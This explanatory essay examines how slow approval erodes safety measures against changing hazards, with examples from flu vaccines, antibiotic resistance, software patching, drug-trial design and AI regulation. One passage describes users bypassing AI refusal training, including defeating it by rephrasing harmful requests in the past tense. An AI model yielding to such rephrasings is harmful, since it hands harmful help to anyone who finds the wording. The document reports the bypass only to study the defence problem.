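# When safety measures are approved more slowly than hazards change

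## Approval time and hazard time

In February 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) chose the strains for that autumn's Northern Hemisphere influenza vaccine. Researchers first reported a heavily mutated variant, subclade K, in October, after the doses had reached clinics and drug stores, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains to be included in fall*. Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues (2026) found in *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* that the vaccine still cut the risk of influenza A serious enough to need a doctor or hospital by 25 to 45 per cent, about as much as in other years.

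Influenza is a mild and well-studied case of a wider problem. Vaccines, antibiotics, medical software and some cryptographic products need approval before use, and the hazard may change while approval is pending. The question is how useful the measure will still be once it is legal to use.

How well a measure works by the time people use it depends on how long approval takes, how fast the hazard changes, and how much each change reduces the measure's protection. The flu strain subclade K looked very different from the vaccine strain in genetic and ferret tests. Yet Gavi's *What happened to the feared 'subclade K' flu strain?* (2026) reports that most of the 243 people whose blood a London team examined already had antibodies that recognised it. We should therefore track a measure's retained value, meaning the share of its original protective effect that remains while people are using it.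 Most of this value can remain even after the hazard changes a great deal.

### From detection to replacement

Somebody has to notice the hazard, design a measure against it, gather evidence that the measure works, and submit that evidence to a reviewer. Once permitted, the measure is rolled out, and a newer version later replaces it. The approval lag is the time from a finished design to permission, which includes gathering evidence and the review. The rollout lag is the time from permission (or from release, if no permission is needed) until most of the people who need the measure are using it.

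Rules set some of these times, and production or physics sets others. Influenza vaccination involves both kinds. Detection depends on laboratories around the world sampling the right patients, and no change in the law would have made subclade K appear any earlier. In the design step, the WHO chooses the strains every February for the northern vaccine and every September for the southern one. National regulators and companies then use that choice to develop, produce and license the vaccine, according to the WHO's *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition for the 2027 southern hemisphere influenza* (2026). In the United States, a committee of outside advisers votes on the strains and the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides. In March 2026 the advisers endorsed the WHO's February choice, according to CIDRAP's *FDA vaccine advisers recommend adding subclade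 K to fall shots*.

The annual strain review is quick, but manufacturers need at least six months to make the doses. *Near-real time mapping of the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza* (Bloom, 2026) puts the time from choosing the strains to using the vaccine at about nine months. Abolishing the review would therefore save very little time. By contrast, a software company can copy a patch to all its customers in minutes, so if it must wait for a certificate, that wait is nearly the whole delay before release.

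Shortening a delay set by physics can require getting through one set by rules. Vaccines based on messenger RNA might cut production time from six months to between six and eight weeks, which could let manufacturers respond to a late variant within the same season. But a new kind of vaccine needs its own approval. In early 2026 the FDA refused to consider Moderna's version, then reversed itself a week later, according to CIDRAP.

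The time needed to gather evidence depends partly on what the regulator counts as proof and partly on biology, since enough people have to be exposed to the virus and either fall ill or stay well. Regulators can relax the standard of proof by accepting a quicker surrogate measure, such as an antibody level, in place of an observed outcome, such as illness prevented. This leaves some doubt about whether the surrogate tracks the outcome. Replacement time also depends on both regulators and biology. The interval between versions may follow a calendar, as it does for influenza vaccines, or it may be as long as it takes to repeat all the earlier stages.

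### Three ways a hazard changes

Some hazards, such as influenza, change whatever the defender does. Bloom counts more than 45 mutations in 18 years in H3N2's haemagglutinin, the surface protein that most protective antibodies attack. *Reduced neutralising antibody responses against emerging 2025/26 influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 subclade D.3.1*, a study of Finnish healthcare workers, reports that the virus changes enough every 3.3 years on average to form a new antigenic cluster, a group of viruses that antibodies against the previous group recognise poorly. If new clusters formed at random, one would appear during a nine-month gap between a vaccine's design and its use about one time in five. The virus would keep changing without a vaccine, because immunity from past infections already puts it under pressure to change.

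Other hazards adapt because people use the measure. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria in a patient and leaves any resistant ones with room to multiply, so it becomes less effective as doctors prescribe it more.

Publishing a measure can also speed up the hazard. When a software company releases a patch for an existing flaw, more attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and they can then use it against anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

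These differences determine when a measure starts to lose effectiveness. A measure against a drifting hazard starts to do so when its designers freeze the design, and the loss continues just as fast during review. An antibiotic awaiting approval has not yet caused resistance to itself, although bacteria may carry resistance that they acquired from related drugs. Delay harms the patients who go without treatment but does little to make the drug less effective. With a software patch, the danger falls mostly between release and installation, and customers who install late may be worse off than before the release. Other things being equal, faster approval therefore helps most against drifting hazards, and it may do little for software users who wait a month to install updates.

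Many hazards combine the three. For example, developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, but newer models bring new abilities regardless of this safeguard, users look for wordings that get around it, and once someone publishes a bypass, other users don't have to find their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, mentions that researchers defeated safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

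### Why approval comes first

Prior approval means that nobody may use a measure or product until an authority or certifier has accepted it. It exists because users have trouble recognising a useless safety measure from experience. Someone who is vaccinated and stays well does not know whether the vaccine worked or whether they were never exposed to the virus.

A safety measure can work without its users being able to tell. When an influenza vaccine is 25 to 45 per cent effective, many vaccinated people still catch influenza, and no doctor could distinguish that effectiveness from zero by personal experience alone. Lucaccioni and colleagues estimated effectiveness by comparing vaccination among patients who tested positive for influenza with vaccination among those who tested negative. Even with data from 19 countries, their estimates for hospital patients aged 18 to 64 ranged from 2 to 29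 per cent. Manufacturers also usually know more about a product than buyers do, and they have an interest in selling it.

A safety measure that does not work can still do harm. People who believe it protects them may drop other precautions, and money spent on it is not available for something better. A measure with harmful side effects is worse, because safety measures often go to very large numbers of people who were in no immediate danger. Stopping a bad measure before release is also easier than withdrawing it after hospitals or companies have built their routines around it. Bengio and colleagues call this tension in AI policy an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench interventions that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

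Prior approval protects only as well as the test it relies on. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. For each month of delay, a certifier of AI safeguards would therefore presumably catch fewer bad safeguards than a certifier of brakes would catch bad brakes.

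Evidence also becomes outdated as the hazard changes. A trial measures protection against the hazard as it was during the trial, so a longer trial can give a more precise result that is less relevant to the current hazard. This weakens the case for long reviews of measures against fast-changing hazards, but some review is still justified, since a vaccine that fails against the strain it was designed for is unlikely to do better against the next one.

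### Slow approval and slow regulation

Complaints that "regulation is too slow" conflate delays in approving protective measures with delays in regulating the technology that creates the hazard. With influenza, only approval delays arise, because nobody can regulate the virus. With AI, both occur, and they call for different remedies.

The European Union's AI Act is an example of slow regulation. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) reports that the law applies in general from August 2026, but that the main duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 for one group of uses and in August 2028 for another. Until then, developers may sell those systems without meeting these particular duties. Once the duties apply, they include something like prior approval. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025)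 lists conformity assessment and CE marking (the manufacturer's mark of compliance with EU law) among the steps that come before deployment of a high-risk system. Depending on the product, the assessment may involve an outside certifier.

One procedure can produce both delays. The high-risk category includes medical diagnostics, and a program that finds tumours earlier is both a protective measure and a possible source of error. Strict assessment holds back careless products, but also good ones and improved versions of them. Telling the regulator to hurry is not enough, because bringing the law into force sooner would end the first delay but cause the second unless assessment were quick.

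### Earlier accounts of the mismatch

The best-known precursor of the argument is the dilemma of control, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change it but doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, decades later, whole economies depended on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that control also becomes politically harder because groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it.

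Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Croy (1996) raises a good objection in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Being able to correct a decision costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could price a system for monitoring it either. Croy replies that prediction comes in degrees, so developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue but need not make every option easy to correct. Requiring fresh approval for every new version of a safety measure makes the measure harder to correct, even though the requirement exists to prevent mistakes.

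Later writing considers relative speed. The business writer Larry Downes proposed a "law of disruption" in 1998: "Social, political, and economic systems change incrementally, but technology changes exponentially". *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption* (Selby, 2010), a review of Downes's 2009 book, traces the phrase and finds his diagnosis stronger than his remedies, which rely heavily on markets. By 2009 the wording had changed to "social, economic, and legal systems", as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *even chinese communists understand the fundamental law of disruption* (2011). The law gives no way to work out how far behind a particular institution will fall, or how much harm the gap will do.

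The legal scholar Gary Marchant gave a more institutional account of what is now usually called the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argues that legal oversight may be slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock and agencies reluctant to revise their rules. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recommended guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards, which organisations can write and change faster than statutes. These measures save time partly by giving up the check that prior approval provides, and their weakness is enforcement. Of 634 such programmes for AI that Marchant and a colleague collected, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

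Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. As an example of a rule becoming outdated, they point out that some governments decide which models need closer risk management by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing when the model answers, which a training threshold does not count.

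In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one respondent called the claim that law lags behind technology "an old argument and not universally true", noting that the EU's data protection law and AI Act are technology neutral. That description fits much of both laws, although the AI Act uses training compute to help classify large models. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers should not try to keep pace with technology. In Dickinson's view, specific rules lock in early designs, favour big incumbents and are hard for agencies to update, whereas the old general law of fraud, contract and injury applies to new technology without amendment.

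The case that Currie and colleagues use to illustrate the pacing problem gives this some support. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Italy temporarily banned it over privacy concerns. The Italian authority could act that quickly because it already had a general law to apply. But compensation after the fact depends on tracing the harm to somebody, and Bengio and colleagues note that this can be hard when a developer, an application builder, a deploying company and a user all contributed to it. General law also does little to help a vaccine maker waiting for a licence. Where a statute requires prior approval, the wait continues until the regulator decides or the legislature changes the requirement.

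## How to calculate what a delay costs

A simple model with invented inputs gives a rough idea of how much protection is lost during a delay. It is only an illustration, but it helps show which delays matter most.

Suppose a measure loses its effect at a constant percentage rate from the day its designers freeze the design. Its protection half-life, h, is the time it takes to lose half of its protective effect because the hazard changes. The total lag, L, is the approval lag plus the rollout lag. At the end of that lag, the measure has 2^(-L/h) of its original effect left. With a half-life of 12 months and a total lag of 6 months, that is 71 per cent.

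The measure keeps losing value after it arrives, until a new version replaces it. If R is the replacement interval, people use each version from month L to month L + R after its design freeze. Averaging over that period gives:

retained value = 2^(-L/h) × (1 - 2^(-R/h)) / (R ln 2 / h)

The first factor is the loss before arrival, and the rest is the loss during use (ln 2 is about 0.69). Times in the table are in months.

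| Half-life (h) | Total lag (L) | Replacement interval (R) | Retained value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 51% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 68% |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 8% |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 27% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 71% |

Cutting the lag from six months to one recovers a good part of the loss against the slower hazard, but still leaves only 27 per cent against the faster one. Even instant approval and rollout would leave only 34 per cent against the faster hazard, because each version stays in use for a year, which is four half-lives. Replacing the measure every month without shortening the lag doesn't help much either. Getting back to 71 per cent takes both monthly replacement and a one-month lag.

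Monthly replacement with a six-month lag also means that six versions are in the queue at any time. If a regulator reviews only one version at a time, and approval takes up most of the lag, the replacement interval can't be much shorter than the lag. Slow approval then both delays each version and keeps it in use for longer.

The average age of the version in use is L + R/2, where L is the lag and R is the replacement interval. When hazards change slowly, cutting the lag by one month therefore helps about as much as cutting the replacement interval by two. With a half-life of 12 months, cutting the lag from 6 months to 3 raises retained value from 51 to 61 per cent, while cutting the interval from 12 months to 6 instead raises it to 60 per cent.

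### Frequent changes can be small

The half-life is different from the time between changes. If a hazard changes every month and approval takes six months, the defence is not necessarily falling further behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares the typical interval between important changes to deployed AI systems with the time needed to assess those changes and respond. It argues that a response slower than the changes does not by itself establish that the gap between capability and control is widening, or that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready.

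The size of each change matters as well as the frequency. If a hazard changes every month and each change removes 2 per cent of the remaining protection, the protection has a half-life of 34 months. If another hazard changes only once a year but each change removes half of the remaining protection, the half-life is 12 months, so protection is lost almost three times as fast.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap may stay within an acceptable margin for some time, and a constant gap may have been unsafe from the start. Retained value also doesn't show whether a measure is adequate, because it is a share of the original effect. For example, a filter that stopped one attack in ten when it was new is a poor filter even if it retains all of its value.

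### Protection that does not decay steadily

The model's first assumption doesn't hold for antibiotics, because resistance to a new drug grows mostly through use. If all of the decay comes from use, it starts at release, and the approval delay L drops out of the formula. With a half-life of three months and yearly replacement, retained value is 34 per cent whether approval took one month or six years. Even the half-life is then only approximate, since the loss depends on how many doses doctors prescribe in those months.

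Other measures fail all at once. A cipher resists every known attack until somebody finds one that works. If such a break is equally likely in any month, the formula still gives the right average over many ciphers, but 51 per cent now means that a cipher works fully about half of the time and otherwise not at all. People who rely on it need a fallback more than a slightly shorter lag. If the time of failure is predictable, delay does no harm up to a certain point. For example, a measure that works perfectly for 18 months after its design freeze and then stops working can have a six-month lag and still protect people fully through a year of use. Each further month of lag leaves a month of that year without protection.

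A single half-life can also hide the protection that people care about most. Suppose a vaccine's effect has a half-life of 3 months against infection and 24 months against severe illness. With a six-month lag and yearly replacement, it retains 8 per cent of its value against infection and 71 per cent against severe illness. Someone who tracked only infections would think it nearly useless and might push through a replacement with very little testing.

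### How long a review should last

So far a shorter lag has always been better, because the formula has no term for the bad measures that reviewers catch. To add one, let b be the measure's value when fresh, q the chance that it is harmful, and c the size of that harm. Without any review the expected harm is cq. Suppose that reviewers remove this harm at a steady rate k, and write λ for ln 2 / h, the rate at which the measure loses value. If rollout is immediate, the net value after a review of length L is:

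b·e^(-λL) - c·q·e^(-kL)

Each extra day of review loses some protection and avoids some harm. Reviewers should stop when the two amounts are equal, which happens at:

best review time = ln(kcq / λb) / (k - λ)

This holds when k is greater than λ and kcq is greater than λb. If only the first condition is met, the first day of review loses more than it saves, so the best review time is zero.

If b = 1, cq = 0.5 and k = 0.5 a month, reviewers remove about 39 per cent of the remaining expected harm each month. With these values, the best review length for a measure with a half-life of 24 months is 4.6 months, which raises its net value from 0.50 to 0.83. If the half-life is 3 months, the best length is about 9 days, which raises the net value only from 0.500 to 0.503, while a 4.6-month review would cut it to 0.30. If the half-life is below about 2.8 months, any review lowers the net value.

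These results depend heavily on k. If better tests double k, the best review for the slow hazard shortens from 4.6 months to 2.9. The best review for the fast hazard lengthens from 9 days to a month, because reviewers can now remove enough harm to justify the wait. Better tests help in both cases, and they raise the net value for the fast hazard from 0.50 to 0.61.

A deadline reduces L but, unlike a better test, leaves k as it was unless the reviewers also get more staff or better data. The FDA recently tried reviewing selected drugs in one to two months under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. The agency combined the deadline with changes that could plausibly raise k, such as more contact with the company and rolling review, in which reviewers start on parts of an application before the rest arrives. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called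 the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. According to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, the agency awarded 22 vouchers but none after May 2026, and has reportedly shelved the programme, although the health department maintains that it continues. Comparing how many faults reviewers missed at that speed and in a normal review would settle the argument over the timeline.

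If reviewers find faults more slowly than the hazard changes (k < λ), the benefit shrinks faster than the expected harm, so every month of waiting worsens the ratio between them. The measure should therefore be released immediately if b is greater than cq, and never if b is less than cq. In this case, any positive time given by the formula for the best time is actually the *worst* time. For example, with a half-life of 3 months and k = 0.1, immediate release has a net value of 0.50, but release after six months of review has a net value slightly below zero.

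Reviewers have more time when a hazard changes more slowly. With a half-life of 24 months and k = 0.5, even a measure with cq = 2, which would do twice as much harm as good if released on the first day, becomes worth releasing after about six weeks. The best time to release it is seven and a half months.

### Waiting for others to find the faults

Software administrators face a similar choice when a security patch comes out. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, modelled it with two curves. The chance that a patch will turn out to be faulty falls over time, as other people install it and report problems. Meanwhile the chance of a break-in rises as attack tools spread. They recommend patching at the first moment when

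p_fail × (cost of recovering from a bad patch) + (cost of installing it) ≤ p_breach × (cost of recovering from a break-in)

The total expected loss is lowest when one risk falls as fast as the other rises, which may happen before or after the point where the two are equal. The review formula above therefore uses their slopes.

Their data are more useful than the rule, because they give a real example of q and k. Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from a public database of software flaws, dating from 1999 to 2001. Vendors issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18 per cent. Half of the bad patches were discovered within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the slowest took 500. If faults surfaced at a constant rate with that average, half would have been discovered within 44 days. Administrators therefore learned much more from the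 early days of waiting than from the later ones, and a constant k is too simple. Beattie and colleagues suggested patching at 10 or 30 days, where the curve of discovered faults flattens. They couldn't calculate the full optimum because the risk of a break-in varies too much between sites to measure well.

These recommendations are more than twenty years old, and attackers now move much faster. But short waits have come back for ordinary updates, because attackers sometimes hide malicious code in such updates. GitHub's Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to the outside code a program uses, now waits by default until a release has been public for at least three days, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Willison (2025) raised the objection that some updates fix security flaws, which someone could exploit during the delay. Willison's answer is to watch security advisories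 closely, which amounts to using a different waiting time for updates with a high λ.

Waiting to patch also creates a free-rider problem. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, because someone has to install the patch early for the others to learn anything. Automatic scanning of new releases reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it, because some faults only show up in use. A certifier that runs its own tests doesn't have this problem, which is one argument for paying for a central review.

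How long to wait before patching also depends on the organisation. *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies* (2012) calculated patching schedules for military and financial organisations. Military organisations, which are less sensitive to cost, tended to do best by patching their networks as soon as a patch arrived. But installing patches on individual users' machines outside the regular schedule cost enough that both types of organisation did better to wait. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* models the vendor's decision by adding the losses from attacks to the cost of developing and checking the patch. In that model too, the earliest release is not always the best.

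### Counting the people who wait

For a hazard that never changes, h is infinite and the retained-value formula gives 100 per cent whether the lag is zero or ten years. That figure is wrong as a measure of the loss from delay, because people go without the new measure for those ten years and some of them come to harm. They lose all the protection it would have given or, if an older version is still in use, only the difference between the two versions.

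Decision analysis of drug approval counts the loss from delay. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) looked for the trial design that would do the least expected harm to patients, both in the trial and outside it. Regulators usually want a useless drug to have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo let both this threshold and the number of patients in the trial vary with the disease.

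Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed a 50 per cent chance that the drug works. If it doesn't work, its side effects still harm the trial patients who take it and, if the regulator approves it by mistake, everyone who takes it later. If it does work, patients are harmed if the regulator rejects it or if the trial takes so long that they suffer in the meantime. Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm from this delay at 0.004 per cent of the harm of rejection for each additional patient per arm (one arm gets the drug and the other gets the comparison treatment). The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm therefore does 4 per cent of the harm that patients would suffer if they never got the drug.

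One analysis compared side effects with disease using American data on deaths and disability from 2010. On a scale where 1 is death, pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, and every drug's side effects were given the same score of 0.07. So for each patient, missing a good drug for pancreatic cancer was about ten times as bad as taking a useless one, while missing one for prostate cancer was slightly less bad than taking a useless one.

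| Disease | Best threshold | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Influenza | 6.0% | 1,744 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1.1% | 2,447 |
| *Conventional trial, 90% chance of detecting a good drug* | 2.5% | 1,345 |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

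In the 2015 analysis, 20 of the 25 diseases had a best threshold looser than 2.5 per cent, which supports the usual citation of this work as a case for approving drugs for deadly diseases more easily. But most of the diseases also needed a larger trial than the conventional one in the table. For 17 of them, the best policy was to collect more evidence and then set a looser threshold. Another five (prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) needed both a larger trial and a stricter threshold. Only pancreatic cancer, liver cancer and cirrhosis needed a smaller trial. Rejecting a good drug does so much harm in this model that it is worth running a trial large enough to detect nearly all good drugs.

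I would put much of that down to the low price of delay, which makes extra patients cheap.

A higher price would make every trial in the table smaller. The results also depend on the assumed chance of success. Increasing it from 50 to 60 per cent for pancreatic cancer drugs would raise the best threshold from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent, so a useless drug would be more likely than not to pass.

The analysis also assumes that diseases don't change. This is reasonable for pancreatic cancer, but the list also includes influenza, HIV and pneumococcal pneumonia, which can change during a trial. If a drug lost some of its effect during the wait, adding each extra patient to the trial would do more harm than Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed, and the best trial would be smaller. Their model and the retained-value formula therefore measure different parts of the harm from delay.

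A more serious objection is that the chance that a drug is bad depends on the approval rule. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) cites an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every drug that reaches a final-stage trial. If approval became easier, some of those candidates would be worth a gamble. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses $200 million as the cost of a trial. At that cost and a 2.5 per cent threshold, a company testing a useless drug breaks even on average only if approval would earn it $8 billion. At a 27.9 per cent threshold, it breaks even if approval would earn it about $720 million. The paper suggests looser thresholds for less lucrative drugs, since a company with little to gain has less reason to gamble. In the review formula, q rises when companies expect a lenient review, so a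 regulator who calculates the best review time from past applications will make it too short.

Regulators have been slow to use these methods. The idea of weighing the two kinds of error against each other is over 60 years old but went unused in drug development until recently, according to *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024). In January 2026 the FDA published a nonbinding draft guideline, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), on trials that combine new data with earlier evidence. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the draft lets a company and the agency agree, in specific contexts, on a design that isn't calibrated to the usual false-positive rate, provided the company justifies the design in other ways.

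Using earlier evidence can raise k, because reviewers start with some of the information they need. The FDA did this with Rebyota, which it approved in 2022 to prevent repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The main analysis of the final trial formally included data from an earlier, smaller trial. This method is riskier when the hazard is changing, because the older data describe the hazard as it was then. Two cancer trials, GBM AGILE and Precision Promise, face a mild form of this problem. They compare new treatments partly with patients who joined the comparison group earlier, so their statisticians correct for changes in outcomes since then.

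## New antibiotics and early resistance to them

Some bacteria are resistant to a new antibiotic before any doctor has prescribed it, and they can become more common while the drug is still in trials. The release date is therefore only a rough starting point for measuring how quickly resistance develops.

### Where resistance comes from

A bacterium can become resistant through a mutation, a chance change in its DNA that alters the part of the cell the drug attacks or lets less of the drug in. It can also receive a resistance gene from another bacterium, often on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that passes between cells. These genes typically code for enzymes that destroy the drug or pumps that expel it. Laboratories report a bacterium as resistant when the drug concentration needed to stop its growth exceeds a cut-off called the breakpoint.

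According to *Simulating the host niche* (Hernandez-Bird and Meirelles, 2026), gene transfer contributes most to the global spread of resistance. This is partly because transferred genes usually slow growth only a little. Most new resistance mutations slow it more, because antibiotics tend to attack essential parts of the cell, and changing such a part usually makes it work less well. Without the drug, ordinary bacteria outgrow these mutants.

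Antibiotic treatment gives resistant bacteria an advantage over ordinary ones. The risk of resistance is greatest at intermediate concentrations, which stop ordinary bacteria but not the first resistant mutants, so long treatment at too low a dose is likely to breed resistance. Resistance doesn't always disappear when treatment ends. In tuberculosis bacteria, resistance to the drug rifampicin greatly slows growth, but a second mutation can restore much of that growth, allowing the resistant strain to persist.

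Bacteria can be resistant to a new antibiotic before it is introduced, because new antibiotics often resemble old ones. Many recent products combine an older β-lactam (the family that includes penicillin) with a new inhibitor, a compound that blocks the enzymes bacteria use to destroy β-lactams. In ceftazidime-avibactam, for example, the inhibitor avibactam has no effect on one group of these enzymes, the metallo-β-lactamases, so nearly all bacteria that make them were resistant from the start. Doctors also help these bacteria spread when they prescribe older drugs that the same enzymes destroy.

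*Molecular resistance mechanisms to newly approved antibiotics* (2026) reviews 15 drugs approved between 2017 and 2025 and concludes that resistance to them emerges quickly, often through genetic pathways that bacteria already had. Cefiderocol, which was supposed to be harder to resist, binds to iron, and bacteria carry it inside through the receptors they use to take up iron. But mutations that damage those receptors let less of the drug in.

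Old resistance is therefore more like influenza drift than like resistance caused by use of the new drug. It can spread throughout the approval lag, so faster approval would preserve some of the drug's protection.

### Sixty days in the laboratory

Daruka and colleagues (2025), in *ESKAPE pathogens rapidly develop resistance against antibiotics in development in vitro*, studied how soon resistance might arise to 13 antibiotics that were either introduced after 2017 or still in development. They exposed bacteria to the drugs, using four species that can cause serious hospital infections: *Escherichia coli*, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, *Acinetobacter baumannii* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Within 60 days of exposure, the bacteria had evolved enough resistance to matter in treatment.

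The team also looked for resistance outside the experiment. Natural populations of the bacteria already contained resistance mutations, so a new drug could select for existing variants. The team also used functional metagenomics, in which researchers put fragments of DNA from a sample into laboratory bacteria and see which fragments let the bacteria survive a drug. They found mobile resistance genes in bacteria from patients, in soil and in the human gut.

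Daruka and colleagues ran the same comparison with antibiotics already in use and found them about as prone to resistance as the new ones. Doctors still cure patients with many of those older drugs, so the 60 days are not a forecast of how long the new drugs will last. The more reasonable, though still disappointing, conclusion is that the new drugs will be no more durable than the older ones.

Laboratory cultures can make resistance look easier to develop than it is in patients. The antibiotic is often the main threat to bacteria in a flask, while bacteria in a patient also face the immune system and a shortage of nutrients. Hernandez-Bird and Meirelles give the example of *A. baumannii* mutants that lack a major component of their outer membrane. These mutants can become highly resistant to certain antimicrobial compounds in the laboratory but grow so poorly in a host that they no longer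 cause disease.

Laboratory experiments sometimes underestimate resistance. *P. aeruginosa* grown in a medium that imitated the lungs of cystic fibrosis patients became less susceptible to two antibiotics without exposure to either. A single-species culture also leaves out most of the bacteria from which that species could acquire resistance genes.

Resistance to fosfomycin, an old drug that has come back into use, has differed between bacterial species. *Assessing the Emergence of Resistance* reports that resistant mutants of *E. coli* seldom persist in patients, though one widespread strain did acquire resistance, apparently when use of the drug rose by 50 per cent. *Effective Treatment for Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infections with Oral Fosfomycin* compared more than 3,500 bacterial samples from before and after the drug's introduction in the Czech Republic. Resistance in *E. coli* went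 from 3.4 to 4.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Enterobacter*, a related group, resistance was already at 45.6 per cent before the drug was introduced and rose to 76.6 per cent. A single half-life for fosfomycin would not describe either group.

Laboratory evolution is good at showing which routes to resistance are open. Daruka and colleagues found some pairings of drug and bacterium in which resistance was less likely to develop, and suggest that narrow-spectrum drugs aimed at those bacteria might stay effective longer. A company could run such tests before paying for trials in patients.

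### What regulators know at approval

A new antibiotic usually takes ten to fifteen years to go from discovery to approval. Chemists spend several years finding a molecule and testing it in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 trials, which check safety and dosing in a small number of people, take about a year. Phase 2 trials in patients take another year or two, and the larger phase 3 trials take two or three years. There are also gaps between the phases while the company analyses results and raises money. The FDA then aims to decide within about eight months of receiving the application if it has priority status, or twelve months otherwise.

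A new antibiotic's molecule hardly changes after the company has chosen it, so most of the time between that choice and approval is approval lag. The regulator's review normally takes up less than a year of this lag. Even if the review were instant, there would still be many years in which resistance to related drugs could spread.

Most phase 3 trials of antibiotics are non-inferiority trials, which test whether the new drug is worse than the standard treatment by more than an agreed margin. If the standard drug cures 90 per cent of patients and the margin is ten percentage points, the company must show with reasonable confidence that its drug cures at least 80 per cent. Trials are designed this way partly for ethical reasons, because doctors can't leave patients with a serious infection untreated or knowingly give them a drug that won't work. Most participants therefore have infections that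 the old drug can cure, and the trial provides little evidence about patients whose infections it can't cure, who most need the new drug.

Companies can try to recruit those patients directly, but there are few of them and they are often very ill. In an article for REVIVE (2026), a website of the non-profit Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), the antibiotic researcher Ursula Theuretzbacher writes that even large multinational trials struggle to enrol enough. Regulators respond by accepting less data and wider margins. They approved sulbactam-durlobactam, a treatment for resistant *Acinetobacter*, based on one main trial. The drug met its margin against the older drug colistin and did less harm to the kidneys, but the regulators acknowledged that the small sample left doubts.

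Such doubts about cefiderocol have lasted a long time. In a small trial of patients with few other options, more of those with *Acinetobacter* infections died on cefiderocol than on the best available alternative. A WHO expert committee declined to recommend the drug for proven *Acinetobacter* infections. A larger trial, published in 2026, did not confirm the extra deaths, but Theuretzbacher points out that doctors still don't know whether to use cefiderocol first or in combination with other drugs.

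Theuretzbacher proposes permanent trials that would continue after approval. Each would cover one kind of infection, such as pneumonia caused by resistant bacteria, and compare several approved drugs at once. Researchers could add a drug when it reached the market and drop one that performed badly, without setting up a new trial each time. Hospital networks in Europe, Asia and the Americas already run similar trials. The main obstacle is money, since small antibiotic companies can't afford comparisons that might favour a competitor.

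This would let regulators keep the early approval date and make up for some of the missing evidence later. It also suits a changing hazard, because a trial that never closes compares how well drugs work against the bacteria now in circulation. The weak point is enforcement, because once a drug is on sale, doctors can prescribe it outside the trial, and the rarest patients, from whom researchers would learn most, may never enrol.

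### Two new drugs for gonorrhoea

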